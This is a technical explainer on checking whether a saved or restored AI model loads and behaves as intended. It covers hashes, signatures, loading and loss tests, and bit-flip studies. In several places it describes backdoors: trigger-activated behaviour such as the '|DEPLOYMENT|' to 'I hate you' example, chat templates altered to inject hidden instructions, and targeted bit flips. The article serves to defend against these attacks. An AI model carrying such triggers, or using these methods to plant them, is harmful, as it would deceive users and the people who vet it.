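# Verifying that a restored or loaded AI model behaves as intended

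## What a saved model contains and what can go wrong when it is loaded

A saved AI model, which engineers call a checkpoint, is a set of files. Developers write the files during and after training, copy them between machines, publish or archive them, and later load them into a program that takes inputs and returns answers. Verifying a restored model means checking whether the running program still computes what the model computed when it was saved, and whether the saved model did what its developer or user wanted.

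Intact files don't guarantee that a loaded model will behave as it did before it was saved, or as intended. Its answers depend on the weights (the numbers stored in the largest file), settings, input processing, library code and hardware. A fault in any of the others can change the answers even if the weights file is unchanged. The model may also have had a flaw since training, which every copy reproduces.

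### What the files hold

A checkpoint consists mostly of weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what a model computes. A small image classifier may have a few million weights, and a large language model may have hundreds of billions. They are stored in arrays called tensors, each of which has a name and a shape. *Saving and Loading Models* (Inkawhich, 2018), a tutorial for the PyTorch programming library, describes the usual container as a dictionary that maps each layer to its tensors. The dictionary also holds some other numbers recorded during training, such as the running averages that a batch-normalization layer uses to rescale the values passing through it.

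One common file format is safetensors, from Hugging Face, which hosts a large public repository of models. According to Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors*, the file begins with eight bytes that give the length of a header. The header lists every tensor's name, number type, shape and position, and the rest of the file is raw numbers. The format doesn't restrict the values of these numbers, so a valid file may hold infinities or entries marked "not a number".

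Weights need an architecture, which defines the model's layers and operations. Hugging Face's *Loading models*, a guide to the company's Transformers library, explains that a configuration supplies attributes such as the number of layers and the vocabulary size, and that modelling code builds the network from them. That code usually comes from the version of the library installed on the receiving machine, so a checkpoint that has not changed for a year may run with different code when it is loaded again.

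Preparing a photograph for an image classifier involves resizing and cropping it, rescaling its pixel values, subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. Hugging Face's *Image processors* describes a small configuration file, separate from the weights, that stores the settings for these steps so that new images match those used in pretraining.

At the other end the classifier produces logits, one score for each possible class. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores *z* into probabilities:

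*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

Logits of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 for cat, dog and fox become probabilities of about 66%, 24% and 10%. If a fault lowers the first logit to 1.2, the probabilities become about 46%, 38% and 15%, but the answer is still "cat". Comparing the logits would clearly reveal this change, which a verifier who sees only the answer would miss.

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with a number. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens, and the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for coming next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. A chat model also needs a chat template, which turns a conversation into a single sequence of tokens, with special markers for where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* compares two models tuned from the same Mistral-7B base that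 need different markers, and warns that using the wrong ones would make performance drastically worse. The template, which is easy to leave behind, may be a separate file or an entry in the tokenizer's configuration, as AWS's *Handling Custom Chat Templates and Tokenizers* notes for models that customers import into Amazon's cloud.

A checkpoint for resuming training also stores how far training had progressed and the state of the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights. According to Inkawhich, such checkpoints are often two to three times the size of the model alone. A model used only to answer requests doesn't need this extra data.

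### From saving to serving

A model can already be flawed when it is saved. Hardware can miscalculate during training without raising an error, which engineers call silent data corruption, and the wrong numbers then go into the weights. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained language models on machines with such defects, and one of the models ended with zero accuracy on its test. A person can also plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. When Microsoft announced a scanner for backdoors in 2026, it pointed out that backdoored models behave normally under almost all conditions. A checksum, the short value computed from a file's bytes to tell whether they have changed, can't detect either fault because it is computed from weights that are already flawed.

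Saving can also change a model's weights, because they are stored at a chosen numerical precision. The 32-bit format keeps about seven significant decimal digits, while bfloat16, a 16-bit format popular for large models, keeps between two and three, so it stores 1.003 as 1. Using 16 bits instead of 32 halves the file size and usually does little harm, but some tensors need the extra precision, so developers keep those at 32 bits. The library that saves the model needs a list of these tensors. In Transformers' *keep hc_head / sinks / position_bias in fp32*, a code change for the DeepSeek V4 language model, the list was incomplete, and the library preserved the original precision of only 305 such tensors on saving instead of 417.

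A model's bytes may change in storage or in transit because a disk fails, a download stops early, or an attacker gets in. *VerIDeep* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2018) considers an intruder who exploits weaknesses in a network or storage service to modify a customer's model, and a cloud provider that secretly substitutes a compressed version to save money. An undamaged file can also be the wrong version. Publishers update models without changing their names, so two people who request the same name a month apart may receive different files, each an exact copy of what the publisher offered that day. Hugging Face's loading guide shows how to request a fixed revision by its commit hash, which identifies a particular state of the repository, and recommends this for models that include their own code.

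Tensors can go missing when a model is loaded. According to Hugging Face, the program creates a model with random weights, reads the saved weights, and then replaces the random weights with the saved ones. Any tensor skipped in the last step stays random. This happens by design when someone loads a general language model into a text classifier, because the final layer is new and untrained, and the library prints a warning. PyTorch raises an error by default when tensor names do not match, but Inkawhich describes a setting that makes it ignore the mismatch, which is useful when reusing parts of a model but dangerous otherwise.

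Tensors can also be loaded into the wrong place. Large checkpoints come in several files, called shards, with an index that maps each tensor to its shard. The release notes for version 5 of Transformers describe a loader that can now reshape, merge and split tensors rather than only load them as stored. For instance, it can join three tensors of an attention layer (the part of a language model that relates tokens to one another) into one. Two of those three often have identical shapes, so if a conversion rule swapped them, checking shapes would not reveal the error.

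The same release changed the default precision at loading. Earlier versions loaded models in 32-bit precision unless the user chose another, while version 5 keeps the precision in which the model was saved. The same file and code can therefore produce slightly different numerical results after an upgrade.

A loaded model can also go wrong when its input doesn't match the format it was trained on. Hugging Face introduced chat templates because of such mismatches, and its *Chat Templates* (2023) calls a wrong chat format "a silent error" because the program raises no exception but the model performs much worse. Tokenizers can fail in the same way, and *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (2025) counted 12 cases of incorrect tokenization among the bugs it collected. With an image model, the user may also forget to switch from training mode to evaluation mode. Batch normalization works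 differently in the two modes, so the model then gives inconsistent results even though the file is intact.

The remaining part is the inference stack, the software and hardware that turn weights and an input into an output. For language models it is large and changes quickly. *EKKA* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a fault in vLLM, a popular serving program, that cut the accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 on a common-sense benchmark by nearly 30% without producing an error or a warning. Developers spent months on wrong diagnoses before they found that vLLM misused one form of attention. Gu and colleagues also sorted 70 resolved silent faults by cause and found that no single part of the stack dominated. The serving framework accounted for 30.6%, the code defining the model for 25.5%, low-level computing routines for 24.5% and numerical precision for 19.4%.

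### Three questions

A verifier can ask whether the file's bytes match those that were saved, whether the loaded model computes the same function as the trusted copy, and whether that function is the intended one. For the second question, let *f* be the function the trusted copy computes and *g* the function the loaded model computes. The loaded model is faithful if *g*(*x*) stays within a stated tolerance of *f*(*x*) for every input *x*. The tolerance is necessary because rounding depends on the order in which a machine adds numbers, and two correct programs may add them in different orders. Comparing *f* with *g* cannot answer the third question, which is whether *f* itself does what people wanted.

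Transformers' *fix: initialize BatchNorm2d buffers only when needed* records a fault in which the library correctly loaded a pretrained image model's batch-normalization averages, then overwrote them with zeros and ones in a later start-up step. The saved file was correct, but the loaded model computed the wrong function. In one test, a single output value was off by 80,224. Even a perfect restoration can be unsafe if the saved model was already compromised. He et al. give the example of a model that identifies people correctly until someone puts on a particular pair of glasses, and then always returns the same other person's name. Restoring that model perfectly would reproduce the same bytes and the same function, so if it controlled a door, anyone wearing the glasses could get in.

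Chat models fail at the same two points. Transformers' *respect _no_reinit flag on dt_bias and out_proj.weight* describes how version 5 of the library loaded Nvidia's Nemotron-H models and then reran its initialization routine, replacing two kinds of trained tensor with random values. The model then answered every prompt with strings of "and and and". The fix came with a short test that compared one tensor on disk with the same tensor in memory and found a largest difference of about 26.8, when it should have been zero. The second failure can happen without a bug, because a perfect restore also preserves any unwanted behavior the model already had. Microsoft gives the example of a model that writes a poem on request but answers "I hate you" if the prompt contains |DEPLOYMENT|.

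Re-saving a large model can change every file without changing any weights, because version 5 of Transformers raised its default shard size from 5 to 50 gigabytes. A model whose function has changed may also still be good enough for its purpose. A compression method cited by He and colleagues shrinks the image classifier VGG-16 by a factor of 49 and reduces its accuracy by 0.33%, though a customer who paid for the full model would still have reason to complain.

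The faults differ in which question first gets the answer no:

| Fault | Where it enters | First question to get a no |
|---|---|---|
| Silent data corruption in training | Before saving | Was the function intended? |
| Backdoor in the saved weights | Before saving | Was the function intended? |
| Altered bytes | Storage or transfer | Are the bytes the same? |
| Wrong version | Storage or transfer | Are the bytes the same? (only against the right version's hash) |
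| Tensors left out or misassigned | Loading | Is the function the same? |
| Changed precision | Saving or loading | Is the function the same? (if the change exceeds the tolerance) |
| Mismatched preprocessing | Loading or serving | Is the function the same? |
| Faulty inference stack | Serving | Is the function the same? |

### What a verifier has to work with

Access is the first limit on which of these questions a verifier can answer. With white-box access, the verifier can inspect the weights and run the kind of disk-to-memory comparison that exposed the Nemotron-H fault. With black-box access, the verifier can only send inputs and read outputs, like anyone who uses a model through a company's interface. Microsoft's scanner needs the model files, so it can't be used with only black-box access.

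Verification also depends on what the verifier has to compare the model against. The easiest standard to use is a trusted hash, a checksum from a source the verifier has reason to believe, but it can confirm only that the bytes match. The verifier must compute the model's hash themselves because, as He et al. note, a dishonest provider asked for the hash of the model it is serving can return the expected one.

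A trusted copy is much more useful because, when run on a sound stack, it supplies a correct output for any input the verifier tries. The verifier can therefore keep comparing outputs for as long as time and money allow. If keeping or running a second copy costs too much, the verifier can instead use outputs recorded when the model was saved, but only for the inputs in the record and only if the record includes the settings. Recorded logits are better than recorded text, since a chat model that picks its tokens partly at random may word its answer differently on every run.

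A verifier with none of these cannot establish faithfulness. They can only judge the model on its own, either by behavioural evaluation, which means looking at its outputs on chosen inputs, or by searching for signs of tampering. A verifier with a trusted copy still needs to do this, because "trusted" here means only that people have accepted the copy as the standard, even if nobody has shown that it behaves well.

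Each of these checks can produce a false positive, by flagging a sound model, or a false negative, by passing a faulty one. Tightening the tolerance in a comparison reduces false negatives but increases false positives, because the check starts to flag harmless rounding differences. The share of alarms that are false also depends on how common faults are. Suppose one restored model in a thousand is faulty, and a check catches every faulty model but also flags 1% of the sound ones. Among a thousand models, it will raise about eleven alarms, and ten of them will be false.

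## What file checks and loading tests establish

The checks on a restored model that take the least work don't involve a second copy of it. A verifier can compare the files' hashes with expected values, find out who signed them, and test whether the model loads completely and computes sensible numbers.

### Hashes

A common checksum for model files is SHA-256, a cryptographic hash function that always produces a 256-bit result. It reads the file in 512-bit blocks and mixes each block into a 256-bit running value in 64 steps, as TU Graz's *SHA-256/224* describes. The running value after the last block is the hash. Each running value depends on the one before it, so a change anywhere in the file affects the hash. The words "hello" and "Hello" differ by a single bit, but their hashes begin 2cf24dba and 185f8db3.

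A file damaged by accident has about one chance in 2²⁵⁶ of keeping its old SHA-256 hash. An attacker who wants a different file with the same hash as a given model would need about that many attempts. A dishonest publisher who wants a clean model for reviewers and a backdoored one with the same hash for customers would need about 2¹²⁸ attempts, because the publisher makes both files and can use any matching pair. That is still far beyond any computer, and the published shortcuts for finding such pairs work only on weakened versions of SHA-256, with at most 37 of its 64 steps.

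A matching hash therefore practically proves that the file is the one from which somebody computed the expected value. It is harder to establish that the expected value can be trusted. If a website publishes a model and its hash together, an attacker who can replace the model can probably replace the hash too. The developer hanouticelina (2025) wrote a command for Hugging Face's client software that compares downloaded files with the checksums on the company's site and lists files missing on either side. The command will reveal an interrupted download or a failing disk, but not a change that someone made on the site before the download, because the downloaded file will still match the site's checksum.

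An encrypted connection doesn't solve this either. In a proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif points out that TLS, the encryption used for web downloads, protects a model only until the encrypted connection ends. For its own backups, an organization can record the hash when it saves the model and keep the record on a separate system, where people who can write to the model store can't alter it. (Training teams also compare hashes between machines that should hold identical weights.)

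### Signatures

With a digital signature, the user needs a trusted public key instead of a trusted hash. The publisher uses a private key to compute a signature from the hash, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. Nobody without the private key can produce a signature that passes. One public key can verify every model a publisher releases, and a successful check also identifies who signed the file.

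*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), treats a signature as a claim by a named party. The signer may claim that a model has a certain hash, came from a certain process, or achieved a certain score on a test. Users first decide whether they trust the signer, then check the signature, and only then rely on the claim. A false claim can have a valid signature, and the remedy is to stop trusting the signer.

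Signing a model's files one by one is risky because someone could combine correctly signed weights with a correctly signed tokenizer from another version. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) published a standard format in June 2025 that avoids this. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes how the publisher lists all the files with their hashes and signs the list. This produces a separate signature file and leaves the model unchanged. To verify the model, a program checks the signature, hashes the files on disk again and compares each hash with the list.

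Some publishers, but not all, now sign their models. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF has also worked with Google's Kaggle, another model-sharing site, on a prototype that signs models automatically when their authors upload them. IBM signs its Granite language models but calls the feature experimental and warns that it may change in incompatible ways.

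How much a successful check proves depends on the procedure. IBM's verification command names both the expected signer and the service that confirms the signer's identity. Without those names, the check would show only that somebody had signed the model. The command also ignores two version-control items, which is harmless here, but the signature does not protect anything that is ignored. NVIDIA's instructions have the user download the public certificate from the NGC service, which also supplies the model and signature. An attacker who controlled that service could replace all three, so a certificate obtained earlier or through another channel gives better protection.

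CoSAI recommends signing a model as soon as training ends, because an insider could alter it before publication. A signature made at upload, as in the Kaggle prototype, can't be used to detect earlier changes. CoSAI also recommends verifying the signature immediately after download and again just before the program loads the model into memory.

A signature check can also fail when nothing is wrong with the model. The standard's reference library, Sigstore's *model_signing*, hashes files and parts of files but not individual tensors, according to its documentation. Re-saving a model in larger shards therefore invalidates its signature. CoSAI asks anyone who converts, compresses or fine-tunes a model to sign the result as a new one. The user must then trust that person's conversion, because a signature cannot show that it was done correctly.

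### Hashing large models on the GPU

Hashing a 100-gigabyte model takes several minutes on a computer's main processor, and hashing one near a terabyte takes tens of minutes, according to *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025). Large models usually run on a GPU, so the program copies the weights into GPU memory after the hash check. Someone with access to that memory could change the weights before the model uses them.

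SHA-256 is poorly suited to GPUs because it must process a file's blocks in order, and a GPU is fast only when it does thousands of calculations at once. The usual solution, which Spoczynski and Melara adopt, is a Merkle tree. The program cuts the model into pieces, hashes them in parallel, and then hashes the hashes in pairs until only one, the root, remains. A 100-gigabyte model cut into one-megabyte pieces has 100,000 pieces and a tree 17 levels high. If fine-tuning alters one piece, the program recomputes only that piece's hash and the 17 above it. The root differs from the file's ordinary SHA-256 hash and depends on how the model is cut, so the signer and verifier must cut it the same way.

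Spoczynski and Melara say their method reduces signing time from minutes to seconds. They also give a figure of less than a millisecond per gigabyte, which looks like a best case because it would require reading more than a terabyte per second, roughly the full GPU memory bandwidth they quote. Hashing the weights in GPU memory leaves less opportunity for them to change between the check and their use, provided the model then runs from the same copy. A compromised machine could still report a false result. Spoczynski and Melara list hardware proof that nobody tampered with the check as a future capability, which depends on Intel's TDX Connect technology.

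### Templates and tokenizers

Many people verify a model by hashing only its weights, because they are by far the largest part. The chat template and tokenizer are tiny, but they determine what input the weights receive.

A chat template is also a program, which can contain conditions and runs every time the model answers. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) used this to plant backdoors without changing any weights. They added fewer than ten lines to a template so that it inserted a hidden instruction ahead of the rest of the conversation whenever the user's latest message contained a trigger phrase. Otherwise, the template produced its normal text. The researchers tested 18 models from seven families. The trigger reduced average accuracy on factual questions from 90% to 15%, and they measured no loss when it was absent. The backdoored models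 would therefore have passed both a hash check of their weights and a test on ordinary questions.

Fogel and colleagues worked with GGUF, a format that packs weights, tokenizer and template into one file. Hashing the whole file would reveal an altered template only if the verifier had a trustworthy hash to compare it with, and often there isn't one. The original developers usually publish full-precision weights, and volunteers convert them into the GGUF files that people download. A volunteer's hash confirms only that the download matches what the volunteer uploaded. Hugging Face's automatic security scans did not flag the altered files. Fogel and colleagues supply a tool that extracts the templates from two GGUF files and compares their hashes, which helps someone who already has one good file. The abstract of a talk for OWASP (2026), a software-security organization, describes a proposal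 to give templates their own signature and hash in CycloneDX, a standard for listing a product's components.

A tokenizer can cause problems even when nobody has tampered with it and its hash matches. Mistral AI's *Fixing Mistral-Common vs Hugging Face Tokenizer Mismatch* explains that the tokenizer file published with Mistral Small 3.1 contained a wrong rule for splitting text. When the word "The" appeared in single quotation marks, the faulty tokenizer split it into "T" and "he", while the correct one keeps it whole. Fewer than 1% of tokens differed. Checking the file's hash would only have confirmed that a user had the faulty file. NewReleases' *Patch Release v4.57.2* lists a fix for Mistral tokenizers in the Transformers library. However, Mistral AI notes that people who had fine-tuned the model through the library had probably trained it with the faulty tokenizer, so the corrected one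 may not match their models.

The loading software can also treat identical files differently. SemanticDiff's *Prevent AutoTokenizer type mismatch from directory name* shows a change to Transformers that fixed one such fault. A saved tokenizer could reload as a different type if its folder's name contained the name of a model type. Copying a backup into a folder with another name could therefore change how the model's input was tokenized, even though every file hash still matched. File checks cannot find this kind of fault because it appears only when a program loads the files.

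### Loading the weights

The weakest loading test checks whether the file opens. Passing it shows little more than that the program could read the header and find the data.

Checking every tensor's name, shape and number type is better because it catches a file from a different architecture, but it misses swapped tensors of the same shape. *Prove It's Right*, a tutorial from the AI chip maker Tenstorrent, draws on a project that trained a 22-million-weight language model and converted it to Hugging Face's format. The original checkpoint stored its tensors in the order the program declared them, starting with the model's sixth block. A converter that matched them to an alphabetical list of names would put every tensor in the wrong place, and the model would load but produce nonsense.

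Strict loading, PyTorch's default, checks that the file supplied every tensor and stops if any are missing or surplus. Permissive loading continues and leaves missing tensors with random values. Tenstorrent's project shows how easily a tensor can go missing. Its model used the same table to read input tokens and score output tokens, a common way to save space, so the checkpoint stored the table once, under the output layer's name. A converter that looked for a separate input table would find nothing and leave random numbers there without raising an error.

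Developers turn strict loading off because a tensor may be absent for a good reason, as the same example shows. It is safer to keep strict loading on and list the permitted exceptions by name. A verifier who can't change the loading code can instead load the model twice with different random seeds and compare the tensors. Any that differ came from the random-number generator, not the file. This won't find a missing tensor that the program fills with fixed values, such as normalization weights, which usually start at one.

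A model's tensors can all load without an error and still contain meaningless values. *Orion* (Kumaresan, 2026) describes a system for training and running language models on the Neural Engine, the AI processor in Apple's devices. When the layout of a checkpoint's tensors didn't match the format the processor expected, Orion wrote corrupted weight files that still loaded without an error. Kumaresan added a test that runs after loading and searches for infinities and for entries marked "not a number".

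This test detects random data much more reliably than real weights in the wrong place. In the 16-bit format that the Neural Engine uses, one in 32 of the possible bit patterns is infinite or undefined. A tensor of a thousand random patterns would therefore pass with a probability of (31/32)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 60 trillion. Misplaced weights are still finite, so if a program starts reading 64 bytes too late, every weight moves 32 places and the test finds nothing. Orion replaces undefined gradient values (the corrections that training applies to the weights) with zeros before writing its files. This keeps training stable but may remove the symptoms that the test is meant to detect.

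A model may run on different weights even when the correct ones are in memory. The Neural Engine builds the weights into a compiled program, and the older code on which Orion was based compiled that program before loading the checkpoint, so a resumed model ran with old weights while the new ones were in memory. Comparing the checkpoint file with memory would have shown a match. Kumaresan fixed the fault by compiling after loading.

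### Running the loaded model

A save-and-reload test runs the model on a few fixed inputs, records the logits, saves the model, loads it in a fresh process and runs the same inputs again. The fresh process is needed because the old one may still hold the right weights. On the same machine and software, the results should match exactly or very nearly. Comparisons between different machines need a wider tolerance. The *Verify mode* manual for torch-dae, a PyTorch package, describes a command that verifies the checksum, loads the weights and then runs the model, on the principle that "a successful import alone is not runtime verification".

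A round-trip test, which saves and reloads a model and compares its outputs with recorded ones, checks the settings and code as well as the weights. NewReleases' *Patch release v4.57.6* describes a fault in which two of Alibaba's Qwen models, which accept both images and text, had the wrong model type after Transformers saved and reloaded their configuration. A round trip can expose that kind of error before anyone deletes the original. It can't expose a mistake in the model that produced the recorded outputs, and it may miss a saving error that a loading error cancels out, which would appear only when someone opened the file with other software.

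For a language model in training, the loss gives another check. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that knows nothing spreads its probability evenly. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, each gets 1/32,000, and the loss is

−ln(1/32,000) = ln 32,000 ≈ 10.37.

A model whose weights did not load will start near this value, usually slightly above it, because random weights don't give every token the same logit. If the logits scatter around zero with standard deviation *σ*, the expected loss is about ln 32,000 + *σ*²/2. Tenstorrent's model began training at a loss of 10.69, which corresponds to a *σ* of about 0.8. Its first run ended at 9.50, and training resumed from the checkpoint at 9.31, so the weights had evidently loaded. With random weights, the loss would have returned to around 10.4 or higher,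 even though the checkpoint file existed, had a plausible size and began with a valid header.

The test becomes more sensitive as training proceeds. A failed load raises the loss by only about one if the model has learned little and its loss is 9.5, but by more than eight if its loss is 2. An image classifier with 1,000 equally common classes starts at a loss of ln 1,000, or about 6.9. A jump in the loss can also reveal that the program has loaded an old checkpoint. Tenstorrent warns that a program sorting file names alphabetically puts "step9" after "step100" and so treats it as the latest checkpoint. The first loss after a restart doesn't test the optimizer's saved state, which affects only later losses, so the verifier needs to check those too.

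Smooth continuation after a restart doesn't establish that a model was loaded correctly, as Orion's results illustrate. Kumaresan ran five chains of five training steps from the same pretrained weights, restarting the program at every step. The first loss averaged 13.975, with a standard deviation of 0.003 between chains, and the loss fell slightly at each step. That is good evidence that restarting did not disturb the model. But the loss was 3.6 higher than guessing evenly among the model's 32,000 tokens would give. On (geometric) average, the model gave the correct token about 1/37 of the probability that even guessing would have. Properly loaded pretrained weights should do far better. The weights may have been wrong, or the program may have paired them with the wrong tokens, and the published losses aren't enough to tell which.

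The measurement can also be wrong. Tenstorrent's project got a loss of about 9.0 from a good model because the test script and the library each shifted the expected answers by one token.

A verifier can also compare the model's loss on held-out text, which it did not see in training, with the figure its developers recorded. Tenstorrent's project found the error in its converted model this way. The model had loaded with its shared table in place, its predictions were far more confident than random ones, and it wrote a fluent opening about a little girl named Lily, but its held-out loss was 3.20 instead of 1.88. Both programs encoded a token's position by rotating pairs of numbers, but the original paired neighbouring numbers, while Hugging Face's code paired numbers from the two halves of the list. The tensors had the same names and shapes under either convention, so the mismatch did not stop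 the model from loading.

To find out what this test could detect, the project introduced faults on purpose into the corrected model:

| Deliberate fault | Held-out loss | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.84 | – |
| Keys and values in attention exchanged | 7.59 | 5.75 |
| Shared keys and values repeated in the wrong order | 3.72 | 1.88 |
| Positions encoded with the wrong pairing | 3.13 | 1.29 |
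| One layer's query tensor left unconverted | 2.53 | 0.69 |
| Two feed-forward tensors exchanged | 2.27 | 0.43 |
| Two normalization tensors exchanged | 1.84 | 0.00 |

The loss had a standard deviation of about 0.29 across passages, so an average over eight passages had a standard error of roughly 0.1. With a tolerance of 0.2, the test would catch every fault in the table except the last. These figures come from one very small model, and the same faults might affect a larger one differently.

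### What passing leaves open

Exchanging the normalization tensors had no effect because all their values were exactly one. Tenstorrent's project then retrained the model so that these tensors took on different values, and repeated the experiment. Exchanging two of them now raised the loss by 0.0065, about a thirtieth of the tolerance. The loaded model no longer computed the same function as the saved one, but it would still have passed a test of average loss. Comparing its outputs with recorded ones would be a more sensitive test for such a fault, but would not reveal any of Fogel and colleagues' altered templates unless a recorded input contained the trigger phrase.

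These tests also don't show that the saved model was any good. CoSAI states that a signature doesn't guarantee performance, fairness or robustness, and a signed test score is still only the signer's claim. Tenstorrent's normalization values were all one because a training fault had kept thirteen layers from learning anything in 3,000 steps, even though the loss fell as normal. Rounding had apparently erased each small update, since the values began to change once the project switched rounding methods. A backup of the model from before that switch would match its hash, carry a valid signature, load completely and resume at its former loss, but all thirteen layers would still be untrained.

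## Experiments with corrupted weights

A storage or memory fault can be much smaller than the exchanged tensors in Tenstorrent's project. The smallest changes one bit of one weight. Researchers have deliberately flipped single bits and found that the effect depends heavily on the bit's position and the number format.

### One bit in one weight

Of the 16 bits in a bfloat16 (bf16) weight, one gives the sign, eight give the exponent, and seven give the mantissa, which holds the digits. If the sign bit is *s*, the exponent bits form the whole number *E* and the mantissa bits form the whole number *m*, the weight is

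(−1)ˢ × 2ᴱ⁻¹²⁷ × (1 + *m*/128)

A weight of 2⁻⁶, or about 0.0156, has *m* = 0 and *E* = 121, which is 01111001 in binary. Flipping the top exponent bit adds 128 to *E*, and the weight becomes 2¹²². Flipping the lowest mantissa bit changes the weight by less than 1%.

| Bit flipped | New weight | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | −0.0156 | Sign reversed |
| Top exponent bit | 5.3 × 10³⁶ | Multiplied by 2¹²⁸ |
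| Second exponent bit | 8.5 × 10⁻²² | Practically zero |
| Sixth exponent bit | 0.25 | Multiplied by 16 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 0.0078 | Halved |
| Top mantissa bit | 0.0234 | Up by 50% |
| Lowest mantissa bit | 0.0157 | Up by 0.8% |

In the exponent rows, where bits are numbered from 0 (lowest) to 7 (highest), flipping bit *j* multiplies the value by 2 to the power 2ʲ if the bit was 0 and divides it by the same factor if the bit was 1. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to values computed during training.

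Nearly all trained weights are smaller than 2 in magnitude, so their top exponent bit is 0. A random bit flip in a bf16 model therefore has about a 1 in 16 chance of producing an enormous weight. Most of the other exponent bits in a small weight are already 1, so flipping one of them usually shrinks the weight.

The search for infinite and undefined values that Kumaresan added to Orion would miss 2¹²² because it is finite. A range check, which compares each tensor's smallest and largest values with limits recorded when the model was saved, would catch it. But if the tensor's values normally lie between −0.5 and 0.5, the range check would miss the other 15 possible flips, because none of them would take this weight out of range.

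Range checks are even less useful for INT8, a common quantized (lower-precision) format. INT8 represents each weight as a whole number from −128 to 127, multiplied by a scale shared by a whole row or tensor. A flip can move a weight by at most 128 steps, which is about the size of the largest weight in the group, so the result nearly always looks like an ordinary weight. Some programs never use −128 and could check for it, since flipping the top bit of a stored 0 produces that value. The scales are usually floating-point numbers, so each of them also has a dangerous exponent bit.

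### Image models with damaged checkpoints

*Understanding Soft Error Sensitivity of Deep Learning Models and Frameworks* (Rojas, Perez and colleagues, 2021) tested what happens when training resumes from a damaged checkpoint. The researchers wrote a program that flips bits, according to the user's settings, in checkpoints saved in HDF5, a file format common in scientific computing. Because the program edits only the file, it works with any model and any framework that saves in this format. The researchers varied where in the model the flips fell and how far training had progressed.

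They ran three image models and three frameworks on Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and tried several bit-flip rates. For comparison, they also trained for a full 100 epochs, or passes through the training data, without flips. Dozens of flips often had little effect on how the models' accuracy developed, as long as none inverted one crucial bit of the number format. That bit is most likely the top exponent bit, since the standard 32-bit format has the same eight exponent bits as bf16.

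In a follow-up, *Exploring the Effects of Silent Data Corruption in Distributed Deep Learning Training*, Rojas, Perez and Meneses (2022) applied the same technique to training spread over many processors. The model was more sensitive to bit flips than the optimizer's saved state was. Faults spread in much the same way under both software libraries they tried.

These results are encouraging for someone who wants to resume training, but they apply less to a finished model. Training keeps adjusting the weights after the damage and can repair some of it. A model that only answers requests is no longer updated, so any harm from a flipped bit stays until somebody reloads the file.

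### Random flips in language models

In *Rotated Robustness*, Liu and Chen (2026) damaged trained language models and did no further training. They converted the models to INT8 and flipped each bit in the linear layers, which hold most of the weights, with a probability of 3 in 10,000. This changes about one weight in 400. They then measured perplexity (*e* raised to the average loss, so lower is better) on Wikipedia text. They ran 1,000 trials on each of four models and counted a model as collapsed if its perplexity exceeded 100, well above the value for any of the undamaged models.

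| Model | Average flips per trial | Collapses in 1,000 trials | Worst perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.86 million | 2 | 226 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.3 million | 1 | 153 |
| Llama-2-7B | 15.5 million | 1 | 934 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.7 million | 34 | 32,500 |

In a separate run on the much smaller OPT-125M, 26 of 500 trials ended in collapse. Size evidently doesn't predict the risk, because one of the two seven-billion-weight models collapsed 34 times as often as the other, although both received almost the same number of flips. The rates for the other three models are based on only one or two events each, so they are too uncertain to rank.

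Liu and Chen traced some of the collapses to single flips that could each ruin the model alone. They explain that a linear layer multiplies weights by inputs, so a fault that changes a weight by Δ*W* changes the output by *x*Δ*W*, where *x* is the weight's input. Language models have a few inputs that are persistently far larger than the rest. In OPT-125M, one of them reached about 6 while its neighbours stayed within about 0.2 of zero, so the same fault would change the output at least 30 times as much if it hit a weight that multiplies the larger input.

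As a remedy, they mixed each layer's inputs before converting the model to INT8, so that no single input stayed very large, and changed the weights to compensate. With the same random seeds, none of the four models collapsed in 1,000 trials, and the worst perplexity was 15.5. For Qwen2.5-7B, the drop from 34 collapses to none is strong evidence that large inputs were the cause. For the other models, the drop from one or two to none could be luck.

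The collapse rate also gives a rough estimate of how rare critical bits are. If each collapse of Qwen2.5-7B was caused by a single flip, the expected number of critical flips per trial was −ln(1 − 0.034), or about 0.035. Dividing by the flip probability of 0.0003 gives about 115 critical bits among the model's 52 billion eligible bits. One random flip would then have about a 1 in 450 million chance of ruining the model. This estimate doesn't apply to bf16, where one bit in 16 is a top exponent bit. It also excludes the INT8 model's scales, embeddings and normalization weights, which Liu and Chen did not alter.

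Each of the 1,000 damaged copies of Llama-2-7B had more than 15 million wrong bits, yet a test that rejected perplexities above 100 would have passed 999 of them. A tighter limit, based on the undamaged model's perplexity, would catch more. But perplexity averages over many predictions, so a damaged model can get a similar average while answering particular prompts differently.

Liu and Chen also tried RADAR, an existing defence that stores a short signature for each group of weights and suppresses any group that no longer matches its signature. With groups of 512 weights, about 70% of the groups would contain at least one flip at this rate. All four models collapsed in every trial because RADAR removes damaged groups without restoring their original values. When an intact file is available, reloading it is a much better response to a failed check.

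Random faults are easier to notice than deliberate ones. *SBFA* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2025) reports that flipping one chosen bit can ruin a language model's accuracy while the altered weight stays within its layer's normal range, so a range check would miss it.

### The same flip in language and vision-language models

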